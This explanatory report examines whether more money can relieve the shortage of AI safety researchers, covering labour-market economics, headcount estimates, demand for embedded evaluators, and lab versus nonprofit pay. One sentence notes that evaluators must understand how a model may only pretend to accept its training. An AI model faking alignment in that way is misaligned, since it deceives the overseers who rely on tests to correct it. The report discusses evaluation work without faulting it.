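# The shortage of AI safety researchers and whether money can relieve it

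## Who employs AI safety researchers, and what a shortage of them means

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does) and testing for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Capability research is meant to make AI systems more powerful or more useful. Many organisations that do or fund safety research report that they can find money more easily than people, and some observers have concluded that further donations to the field achieve little. Whether that follows depends on what the researchers do, who else wants to hire them and what "shortage" means.

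Much of the work is experimental. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how empirical researchers write programs and test existing models to find risks and ways to reduce them. A smaller number of researchers work on theory, proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks for the properties a safe system should have. Research leads propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, while contributors carry out the research. Most leads have a doctorate. Strong software engineers can apply for contributor jobs in empirical research without any background in machine learning.

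Safety research and capability research require nearly the same skills. 80,000 Hours suggests that people unsure of their aptitude for safety work take an ordinary machine-learning job to find out. The hiring tests it reports mostly measure general engineering ability. Google DeepMind's safety team, for instance, was probably interested in interviewing anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Someone who can do that can also get a job making models more capable, so safety and capability employers compete for many of the same people.

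Some projects can be classed as either safety or capability research. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on common safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them, and found high correlations for many of the benchmarks. A team that raises such a score may only have made its model more capable in general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes a stricter standard, under which safety research should improve safety relative to capabilities. Its example of work that can meet this standard is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike those a model has seen before. By that standard, some people with "safety" in their job title are doing capability research, so a donor who pays for one more of them gets less safety research than the job title suggests.

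### The employers and who pays them

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, employ safety teams and pay them from investment and sales revenue. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Independent nonprofits rely largely on philanthropy. A leading funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

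In universities, professors and their doctoral students do safety research, paid for by a mixture of university salaries and outside grants. One source of grants is the Alignment Project, a British fund for outside researchers that is financed by public bodies, charities and AI companies. It has over £27 million for some 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. 80,000 Hours points out that much relevant university research, for example on hidden "backdoors" in models, isn't labelled as safety research.

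Taxes fund government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, recruited from companies, universities and nonprofits. It tests leading models before release and runs the Alignment Project.

A philanthropist can raise pay directly at nonprofits and, through grants, at some universities. AI labs set their own pay and hire from the same pool of researchers.

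### What economists mean by a shortage

A shortage of researchers can mean that good ones are rare, that the world should have more of them, or that employers cannot fill their posts. Economists generally use the word in the last sense. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a sustained imbalance in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions.

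Suppose nonprofits want 150 researchers at $200,000 a year, but only 100 people are willing to work for that. The shortage is 50. At $260,000, perhaps 120 people would come, but the nonprofits might then want only 120, which would end the shortage. Higher pay would have filled 20 of the empty posts, and the employers would have given up on the other 30. Barnow and colleagues heard a similar account of American pharmacists. Grocery shops opened pharmacies, existing pharmacies lengthened their hours, and posts became hard to fill. Wages rose, and demand for pharmacists then declined.

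Rarity alone does not produce a shortage in this sense. If only thirty people in the world could direct an alignment group, and pay rose until only thirty groups wanted a director, there would be no vacancies, though society might still want more directors. Barnow and colleagues call this a "social demand shortage", a term they take from the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, in which the market produces less of something than society would like. Safety research is a plausible case, because most of the people it might protect pay nothing towards it. Society could need more safety research even if a donor's money would not produce it.

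The dispute is older than AI safety. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked whether there was a shortage of scientists and what such a shortage would mean. One early answer was that demand can grow faster than supply can. Physicians are the standard example, since they take many years to train.

Vacancy figures for single occupations rarely exist, so Barnow and colleagues look at what employers do. Employers who face a real shortage can be expected to advertise more widely, raise pay, lower their entry requirements, train people themselves or automate part of the work. If they do none of these things, there is reason to doubt their claim of a shortage. Even with good evidence, it is hard to say where a shortage begins, because a healthy labour market always has some vacancies and there is no agreed threshold for how many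 make a shortage.

The supply of labour depends on each person's *reservation wage*, the lowest pay at which that person would accept a particular job. An engineer who earns $500,000 at a frontier lab and cares about safety might join a nonprofit for $220,000 but no less. The engineer's reservation wage for the nonprofit job is then $220,000, even though the lab pays more.

The *elasticity of labour supply* is the percentage rise in the number of people willing to work when pay rises by one per cent. If a 10 per cent pay rise increases that number from 200 to 210, or by 5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5.

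An *additional researcher* is someone who does safety research but would not have done so without the spending. If a training programme takes ten people and seven of them would have entered the field anyway, it has added three researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, is not an additional researcher, because he was already working on safety as chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. Some of the people Resolution hires may be additional researchers.

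### "Talent-constrained" and "funding-constrained" since 2015

The argument about people and money in AI safety developed within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their donations and careers. Many early members planned to "earn to give" by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that too many were doing so. It called a cause talent-constrained if one more paid worker with a certain skill would bring much more progress than extra funding equal to that worker's salary. A funding-constrained organisation has suitable people or projects but lacks the money to pay for them.

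AI safety was one of the article's examples. Elon Musk had just given $10 million, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, the amount it thought the remaining good proposals needed. Other wealthy funders were willing to pay researchers but saw too few good candidates. The article said that raising salaries "won't help significantly", because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested.

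The definition is odd, because if an employer can hire the worker at the stated salary, the money and the worker are nearly interchangeable and neither can be worth much more than the other. So something must stop a talent-constrained employer from turning money into staff. Low pay is the most obvious candidate. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* cites an essay by Vipul Naik suggesting that organisations might simply not be paying enough. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* went further, proposing to call an organisation talent-constrained only if it cannot readily hire the people it needs "despite offering competitive compensation". On this view, organisations often lack people because they lack money. The essay's best evidence was that organisations in the movement struggled to find experienced staff, who often stood to lose hundreds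 of thousands of dollars by joining, while highly qualified young applicants could not get hired. Low pay would explain that pattern, but so would a lack of people to supervise the young applicants.

80,000 Hours had moved away from talking about talent in general by 2018. It wrote that fields lack specific skills, and that AI safety lacked both machine-learning researchers capable of field-defining work and people able to run small nonprofits. An organisation could be short of people, money, both or neither, since management capacity or ideas might be holding it back instead. 80,000 Hours advised employers to seriously consider higher salaries, but did not expect them to solve the problem fully, given the costs of searching and training.

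The largest claim for a surplus of money came from Benjamin Todd in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). Todd estimated that effective altruism had about $46 billion committed across all its causes and about 7,400 active members. The funds had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015, while membership had more recently grown by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Todd illustrated the resulting "funding overhang" with round numbers. Spending 2 per cent of a $50 billion fund each year would provide $1 billion. Employing 30 per cent of 7,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $225 million, leaving $775 million a year with nobody to spend it on.

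Todd called the estimates extremely rough. The conclusion also depends heavily on the salary assumed. The movement has an enormous surplus if it pays charity salaries, but paying the same 2,250 employees about $444,000 each, the salary of a well-paid engineer, would use up the whole $1 billion.

About $16.5 billion of Todd's total belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Todd warned that its value could easily fall by 80 per cent. In May 2022 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022) cited an estimate that one founder alone, Sam Bankman-Fried, was worth $24 billion. FTX collapsed that November. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new funding commitments for work on the long-term future, including AI risk. The pause was over by January, when *We're no longer "pausing most new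 longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) reviewed the reasons for it. The foundation had more projects to choose between and would have to fund a smaller share of them, and a fall in Meta's share price had made matters worse. Researchers who had looked scarce a few months earlier now had to compete for grants, although their number and skills had hardly changed.

Large sums are available again. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and related work in 2026, and again reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It is also short of staff itself, the problem named in the title of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It encourages the organisations it supports to budget for higher salaries, the remedy the 2015 article dismissed.

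### The claim in steps

The argument against more funding has four steps. Its conclusion is about the marginal effect of funding, which is the effect of the next dollar, rather than the average effect of all the dollars so far.

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Few people are qualified to do safety research. | How many researchers are there, and how many do employers want? Can training and supervision produce more? Can AI systems do part of the work? |
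| 2. The able ones have better-paid offers. | What do safety and capability jobs pay? What would move a researcher out of a capability job? |
| 3. Extra money therefore raises pay more than it raises the amount of research. | How many more researchers does a higher salary bring? |
| 4. Funding therefore has little effect at the margin. | What does an extra dollar achieve in its best use? |

A small example from the 2018 article by 80,000 Hours shows the arithmetic part of step 3. An organisation has ten staff, each paid $100,000. To attract an eleventh it must offer 10 per cent more, and in fairness it gives everyone the rise. The payroll goes from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the eleventh person costs $210,000. If *w* is the salary, *e* is the elasticity of supply and everyone receives the same pay, one more researcher costs about *w*(1 + 1/*e*). The newcomer's salary is *w*, and the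 rises for existing staff add *w*/*e*. At an elasticity of 1 the total is twice the salary, roughly as in the example. It is three times the salary at 0.5 and 1.25 times at 4. An employer that can pay newcomers more without raising everyone else's pay avoids much of this cost.

Government research spending offers a precedent. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) observed that most of this spending goes on salaries and that the supply of scientists responds weakly to pay. Using American wage data, he found that a significant part of any increase in public funding went into higher wages, and that conventional estimates of what the funding achieved might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Private firms also had to pay their scientists more, so the public money displaced some private research. Funding for AI safety could likewise raise what labs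 must pay capability researchers, which a donor worried about the pace of AI might not mind.

Even at the top of Goolsbee's range, about two thirds of the expected effect remains. The precedent supports a discount on what money achieves, but step 4 requires a far larger one. A high price alone doesn't establish step 4 either. A researcher who costs three times the advertised salary is still worth hiring if the donor values the research at more than that, and a donor who finds salaries a poor use of money can pay for training, supervision or computing instead.

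## How many researchers there are and how many are wanted

The most detailed headcount of the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. McAleese estimated that about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs worked on AI safety in 2022, and about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in 2025. The non-technical group works on policy, governance and advocacy at organizations ranging from the European AI Office to the campaign group Pause AI.

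### Counting the researchers

McAleese searched for organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the number of safety staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research. The final number for each was "an intuitive guess". The technical list for 2025 has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time-equivalent staff, an average of nine each. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, with 31. More than half have five people or fewer.

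A curve fitted to the technical figures gave growth of 21 per cent a year in staff and 24 per cent in organisations. For non-technical work, the rate was about 30 per cent. The headline totals imply faster growth, since a doubling in three years is 26 per cent a year and a rise from 100 to 500 in the same time is 71 per cent. Some of that rise probably comes from the 2025 list including organisations that the 2022 count missed.

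The 21 per cent growth figure, on the other hand, is probably too low. For simplicity, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had its present staff, so the model includes Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower. One reader remembered at most 30 researchers in 2015, where the model has about 50, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high.

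Most of the readers who commented thought the 2025 total was too low. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley is listed with 10 technical FTEs, but a researcher there put the number at 18. The researcher also pointed out that many academics do safety research without using the label or joining a safety organisation, and that several Chinese groups were missing. Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upwards since 2022, and inferred that the true current figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. However, the assumption of constant staffing had itself raised the early figures, which weakens that inference.

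Some of the non-technical entries are too high. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which also studies the ethics of AI and its place in the humanities. Someone who works there guessed that a quarter of them dealt with the risks of very advanced AI.

The frontier labs are the largest source of uncertainty. McAleese estimated 40 researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, counting only teams that work full-time on technical safety and judging their size partly from their published research. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000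 employees, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

Hiring can't explain a rise from 15 to 200 at OpenAI in six months, so the two writers must have been counting different things. A broad definition of safety staff can include people who block abusive users or filter harmful answers, and Mentat points out that the 3.4 per cent figure is given without a definition.

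Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's full count in 2026. A crude update replaces the 85 FTEs at the three labs with Olson's 373, and the 50 at the AI Security Institute with the 100 technical staff it now reports, for a total of about 940. This mixes definitions and leaves every other organisation at its 2025 size, but about 1,000 technical staff seems a reasonable guess for 2026. The true number could easily be 50% higher.

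### Why the ratios to capability researchers differ

Published estimates of the ratio of capability researchers to safety researchers range from about 30 to 1 to about 300 to 1. The highest, which has circulated since 2023, compares 100,000 machine learning researchers with the 300 technical safety researchers in McAleese's first count. The 100,000 is a guess based on the 30,000 people who attended one conference in 2021. Many of those 100,000 work on medical images, translation or other specialised uses, and have little to do with making frontier models more powerful.

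Another comparison from the same time was between the seven people on one OpenAI alignment team and the company's 400 or so employees. Olson makes a similar comparison for 2026 but defines safety more broadly. In both, the larger number includes lawyers, salespeople and office managers. If only a third of the staff at Olson's four labs did capability research, there would be about ten capability researchers for each safety employee, not 28.

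*Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on an online wiki about AI risk, estimates that the world spends $700 million to $1.25 billion a year on safety and over $100 billion on AI capabilities. Much of the capabilities spending goes to chips and buildings, so it is a poor guide to how many people work on capabilities.

| What the comparison covers | Capability side | Safety side | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
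| Researchers worldwide, 2023 | 100,000 in all machine learning | 300 | 300 to 1 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 400 employees of all kinds | 7 on one team | 60 to 1 |
| Four frontier labs, 2026 | 11,000 employees of all kinds | 373, undefined | 28 to 1 |
| Yearly spending | Over $100 billion | $0.7–1.25 billion | 80–140 to 1 |

None of these is a count of capability researchers as such. One of McAleese's readers estimated that their number was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, faster than the 21 per cent for safety researchers. If both rates were right, the ratio of capability to safety researchers would rise by 7 to 16 per cent a year. But the 21 per cent is probably too low, so the two fields may be growing at about the same rate.

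Safety employers could fill every post even if capability researchers outnumbered their staff by 300 to 1, so a high ratio doesn't establish a shortage. The ratio is more useful to a donor as a measure of how many people safety employers could recruit from. If there are 100,000 machine learning researchers and one in a hundred of them moved to safety, the technical safety field would double. That is a reason to think that more than a few people could do the work, but it doesn't show what would persuade them to.

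### Signs of demand

Some discussions of how many researchers are "needed" are about how many society should have, not how many employers would hire. In reply to a reader, McAleese compared AI safety with large scientific projects, such as the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 2,000. The figures came from ChatGPT with web search. McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. On that view the field should be two or three times its present size, but the comparison doesn't show that there are two thousand jobs available.

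Nobody publishes how many people AI safety employers would hire at a given salary, so observers infer it from advertised posts, the time employers take to fill them, hiring plans and what employers say about how hard it is to hire.

Job advertisements show which skills employers want, but they are a poor guide to the number of vacancies. Nearly half of the AI-lab posts in one analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board called for information-security skills, and many recent advertisements are for people to test models for dangerous behaviour. But one advertisement may cover five hires, or stay up all year in case somebody exceptional applies, and organisations often find research leaders through private contacts. The same kind of work also appears under "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), "preparedness" and "trust and safety", so a search for "AI safety" misses much of it,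 and a wider search picks up jobs that have little to do with preventing serious harm.

Every employer that is hiring has some open posts, so vacancies alone don't show a shortage. The average number of vacancies is the number of hires per year multiplied by the average time, in years, to fill each post. A lab that hires 24 people a year and takes three months to fill each post has six vacancies on average, even without a shortage. Searches that were getting longer would be better evidence, provided that the employer had not raised its standards or let its pay fall behind. There are no published figures of this kind for safety jobs, only stories of organisations that have looked for a leader for a long time. A search can also be long because the employer sets several rounds of tests.

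Budgets show that an employer could pay more people, but not how many it wants to hire. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year including overheads, that is enough to employ nearly 180 researchers for a year, though some of the money will go on computing. METR had about 31 technical staff in 2025. Many research managers have no fixed number of posts in mind and would hire anyone good enough, so an outsider cannot count how many people they want.

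Most claims of a shortage rest on employers' own reports. METR, for instance, has had difficulty hiring. Such reports are worth taking seriously, because the people who read the applications know what was wrong with them. But complaining of a lack of candidates is easy, and employers who do so seldom add "at the salary we offer". A useful test, from Barnow and colleagues, is whether the employer has raised pay, relaxed its requirements or begun to train people. Reports can also understate a shortage. When an organisation can't find a director, one of its researchers may take the job out of duty, so the post no longer counts as vacant even though the person in it isn't suitable.

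No one has measured demand for AI safety researchers, so any precise figure for the "talent gap" rests on an assumption about demand. If supply and demand are both 600 today, and supply grows by 21 per cent a year while demand grows by 40 per cent, the gap after five years is about 1,670 researchers. That gap is entirely a result of assuming 40 per cent growth in demand. Such figures deserve little trust, particularly on sites that compile them by machine.

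Figures often change meaning when one page cites another. *Safety Research & Resources*, which describes the gap as widening, labels McAleese's 1,100 FTEs "Total Safety Research", though nearly half of them work on policy, governance or advocacy. *Safety Spending at Scale* cites a model-based recommendation for three to ten times more funding than a baseline of about $500 million a year, but its own estimate of current spending is up to two and a half times that baseline. An automated check by Longterm Wiki also found a problem with a claim that 2,000 to 3,500 people do full-time safety research. The source referred to a few thousand people working on major AI risks of all kinds.

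### New demand for outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators are a new source of demand in 2026, and one that is easier to observe. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting these outsiders, who have lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier labs. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation.

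Few evaluators are embedded in AI companies so far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that a six-person METR team had moved into Anthropic's offices by October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, and is in early talks with several others. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but OpenAI had announced no plans for embedded evaluators by 19 October, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

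Even modest teams would require many evaluators compared with the existing supply. Five labs hosting six evaluators each would need 30, about as many as METR's whole technical staff in McAleese's count. The three organisations McAleese classed under evaluation (METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute) had 100 technical FTEs in total.

The planned investment would pay for far more than that. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined spending would average at least $400 million a year. If half of that $400 million went on staff who cost $400,000 each, it would employ 500 people, nearly as many as are on McAleese's technical list. This is a rough indication of scale rather than a forecast, because the companies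 haven't published a hiring target and Accenture may instead retrain people it already employs.

Few people who are able to evaluate frontier models are free to do so. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of these models can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to accept its training. People often learn this at a frontier lab, where they also receive shares. Anthropic's conditions rule out anyone who owns equity in the company under evaluation, so some candidates would have to give up their shares as well as their salary.

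The labs won't necessarily pay for outside evaluators. IT之家 reported that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the arrangement, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. It depends on other individuals, charities and public bodies, so a lab's decision to admit evaluators can create posts that philanthropists have to fund. METR used to regard the labs' reluctance to share access as a bigger obstacle than its own lack of staff. Where a lab does grant access, staffing is more likely to be the limit. The six people now at Anthropic already worked for METR, so they add to the amount of safety research only if METR can replace them in their previous work.

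### How a post can attract hundreds of applicants and stay empty

Some AI safety posts attract hundreds of applications and remain unfilled because almost none of the applicants can do what the employer needs. Application counts also overstate the number of candidates available per post, because people apply for more than one. If 500 people each apply for the same 20 posts, each post gets 500 applications, but there are only 25 people per post.

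A surplus of candidates overall can hide a shortage of research leaders. Suppose that employers want 100 junior researchers and 10 research leaders, and that 400 juniors and 4 leaders are looking for work. There are 404 candidates for 110 posts, but six of the leaders' posts must stay empty. This also reduces the number of juniors who can be hired. If each leader can supervise five juniors, the four leaders can take on only 20, and the other 80 junior posts disappear or never open. That leaves 380 juniors without work, even though employers truthfully complain that they can't find enough people.

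The supply of researchers has to match demand at each level of skill. Three levels are enough for most purposes: newcomers, who need a supervisor; independent researchers, who can complete a project without one; and research leaders, who supervise others.

There are more newcomers than posts for them. Research fellowships, which pay newcomers to work under a mentor, are expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, at least twice the size of the whole technical field. A field of a thousand that grows by 21 per cent creates about 210 new posts a year, or roughly one for every ten of these fellows. The comparison is rough because people who leave the field also free up posts, some fellows attend more than one programme, and others return to a degree or take jobs that aren't included in any count of safety staff. Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a shortage of newcomers.

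Employers' complaints are most specific about the lack of independent researchers. In 23 interviews conducted by MATS, a large fellowship programme, hiring managers said they look for people who can contribute with little supervision, because they have nobody to provide it. Information-security specialists and embedded evaluators are mostly at this level too. Frontier labs would hire many of these people to do capability research, so the number of vacancies depends heavily on what safety employers pay. The evidence supports a shortage at current salaries, but doesn't show how many posts would stay empty if salaries were higher.

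People in the field are most confident about a shortage of research leaders, although they have the least data on it. There are some indirect signs. At a growth rate of 24 per cent, McAleese's 67 organisations would gain about 16 more in a year, and each would need a leader. Research managers, who supervise projects but need not be outstanding researchers, are reportedly among the hardest people to find. But nobody has counted the vacancies for leaders or established how many capable founders fail to get money. The small number of grantmakers is another constraint. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world assess applications for AI safety funding, and a capable founder may have to wait for one of them. A new organisation that finds both a leader and a grant can hire some of the newcomers whom existing ones have turned away.

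## What safety work and capability work pay

OpenAI and Anthropic pay safety researchers and capability researchers similar salaries. Pay differs much more between labs and other employers, and job advertisements understate this gap because they list the salary but not the value of the shares. *Total compensation* is salary, bonus and the yearly value of any shares. At a nonprofit or a government institute it is little more than the salary, while at a frontier lab the shares can be worth more than the salary.

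### Universities, government and nonprofits

Universities pay the least. Postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary jobs after a doctorate, earn around $50,000 a year in the United States, according to *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered similar pay of £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year post in June 2026. It offered about twice as much for a permanent post in fundamental AI research.

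The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) pays more than that by adding a "technical allowance" to civil-service salaries. *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, an advertisement from August 2026, gives a scale of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is allowance. The allowance is ordinary pay, according to UK AISI's *Careers*, but it doesn't count towards the pension. The institute pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into the pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top of the scale.

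Even so, the institute pays far less than the labs in its own city. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) listed a salary of £250,000 to £270,000. The bottom of that range is 72 per cent above the institute's highest salary, not counting any shares.

Among the nonprofits, METR has chosen to compete on salary. In 2024 it offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. According to its job listings (METR, 2026), it was offering $250,000 to $450,000 for a research post by March 2026, and $285,548 to $503,116 for its main research job in June, with the possibility of much more for exceptional people. The highest range so far, which goes up to $578,583, is in the August listing *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, for people who can reconstruct cyberattacks by AI agents from the digital traces.

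METR's *Careers* now describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and the advertisements support this. But METR is unusually well funded, and many of the nonprofits with five or fewer staff probably pay much less.

METR still can't find enough people despite these rises, so by Barnow and colleagues' test its shortage looks real. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in August 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider article. But METR has matched only part of what the labs offer. Its president, Chris Painter, said lab employees who joined would get similar pay but no shares.

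### Safety and capability posts in the same lab

OpenAI has advertised identical salaries for several pairs of safety and capability posts. Its *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* develops safeguards against severe misuse and misbehaviour by models, while its *Researcher, Synthetic RL* does mainly capability work, on training models in simulated environments. Both posts were advertised at $295,000 to $445,000, as was *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*.

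Another two posts, both at OpenAI, each pay $380,000 to $500,000. The safety post is *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, and the capability post is *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)*, which involves improving the models behind ChatGPT. Applicants for the safety post don't need previous experience in safety work, so some people could apply for either.

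A few capability posts have higher maximum salaries. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* lists a salary range of $300,000 to $600,000 for people who design the architecture of the company's main models.

Anthropic raised its advertised pay for alignment research during 2026. In January its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* post offered $315,000 to $340,000. Its *Research Engineer, Pre-training* post, for work on the first and most expensive stage of training a model, offered $340,000 to $425,000, so the top of the capability range was 25 per cent higher. On 6 March Anthropic advertised the alignment post again at $350,000 to $500,000. *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026), posted the same day, offered the same range for work on the later stages of training, which affect both a model's abilities and its safety.

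By June the top salary advertised for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* post had reached $850,000. Anthropic has advertised the same range for a safety post in the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, so the figure doesn't necessarily reflect a new premium for capability work. Salaries were also rising so fast that comparing March and June figures is a poor way to tell how the type of work affects pay.

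The table converts pounds at the October 2026 rate of about $1.32.

| Post | Date | Salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US postdoctoral researcher, estimate by Epoch AI | May 2026 | About $50,000 | None |
| Two-year research post, Alan Turing Institute | June 2026 | £45,505–£51,465 ($60,000–$68,000) | None |
| Permanent AI research post, Alan Turing Institute | 2026 | £96,000–£115,000 ($127,000–$152,000) | None |
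| Technical staff, UK AISI | August 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 ($86,000–$191,000) | None |
| Researcher, METR | June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | None |
| Cyberattack investigator, METR | August 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 | None |
| Safety: alignment, London, Anthropic | February 2026 | £250,000–£270,000 ($330,000–$356,000) | Extra, amount not stated |
| Safety: alignment, San Francisco, Anthropic | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Extra, amount not stated |
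| Capability: post-training, Anthropic | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Extra, amount not stated |
| Capability: pretraining, Anthropic | June 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 | Extra, amount not stated |
| Safety: severe risks, OpenAI | August 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | Extra, amount not stated |
| Capability: simulated training, OpenAI | October 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | Extra, amount not stated |
| Safety: AI agents, OpenAI | September 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 | Extra, amount not stated |
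| Capability: ChatGPT models, OpenAI | October 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 | Extra, amount not stated |
| Capability: model architecture, OpenAI | November 2026 | $300,000–$600,000 | Extra, amount not stated |
| Best-paid lab researchers, estimate by Epoch AI | May 2026 | Over $30 million in total | Included in the total |

The equal salary ranges in the advertisements suggest that a researcher who moves from capability to safety work inside a lab would lose little or no pay. But the advertisements don't show whether a lab places capability researchers nearer the top of the range or gives them more shares.

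This makes hiring harder for nonprofits, because they compete with the labs' safety teams as well as their capability teams. Someone who cares about safety can work on it at Anthropic and receive shares too. If a nonprofit hires that person away, the field gains a researcher only if Anthropic fills the vacancy with someone new to safety.

### What the shares are worth

Company accounts give a rough idea of the amounts that the advertisements leave out. OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 employees £87 million in wages and £168 million in shares in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report. That is an average of about £2.3 million each, more than double the previous year's £1.1 million.

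The average covers salespeople and government-relations staff as well as researchers, and the best-paid researchers raise it. Wages alone averaged about £790,000 per employee, or just over $1 million, well above any salary in OpenAI's advertisements. Bonuses may explain the difference, in which case the advertised salaries understate even what employees receive in cash.

Anthropic pays similar amounts. Hale reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) that its staff cost it an average of over $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year. This is higher than the top salary in any of the Anthropic advertisements above, so much of it must be something other than salary, presumably shares. Epoch AI estimates that ordinary researchers at frontier labs receive about $1 million a year in total.

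For example, a researcher might be choosing between a lab that offers a salary of $450,000 plus shares worth $600,000 a year at today's price, and a nonprofit that offers $450,000 and no shares. This example assumes that the lab fixes the number of shares at the start, the researcher stays for four years, and any change in the share price happens immediately and lasts. The totals before tax are as follows.

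| Share price | Lab, four years | Nonprofit, four years | Gap | Nonprofit salary needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $2.4 million | $1,050,000 |
| Halved | $3.0 million | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | $750,000 |
| Doubled | $6.6 million | $1.8 million | $4.8 million | $1,650,000 |

The two salaries are equal, so the whole gap in pay comes from the lab's shares. Even if the share price halves, the lab pays two thirds more than the nonprofit. METR is in roughly the same position as this nonprofit. The AI Security Institute is in a worse position, because its salaries in London are at least £105,000 lower than Anthropic's, before counting shares.

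The last row also describes someone already at the lab who received the same grant when the shares cost half as much. That person's shares are now worth $1.2 million a year, and anyone who leaves gives up the shares they have not yet received. A nonprofit that recruits from a fast-growing lab may therefore have to compete with pay much higher than the lab is offering new employees.

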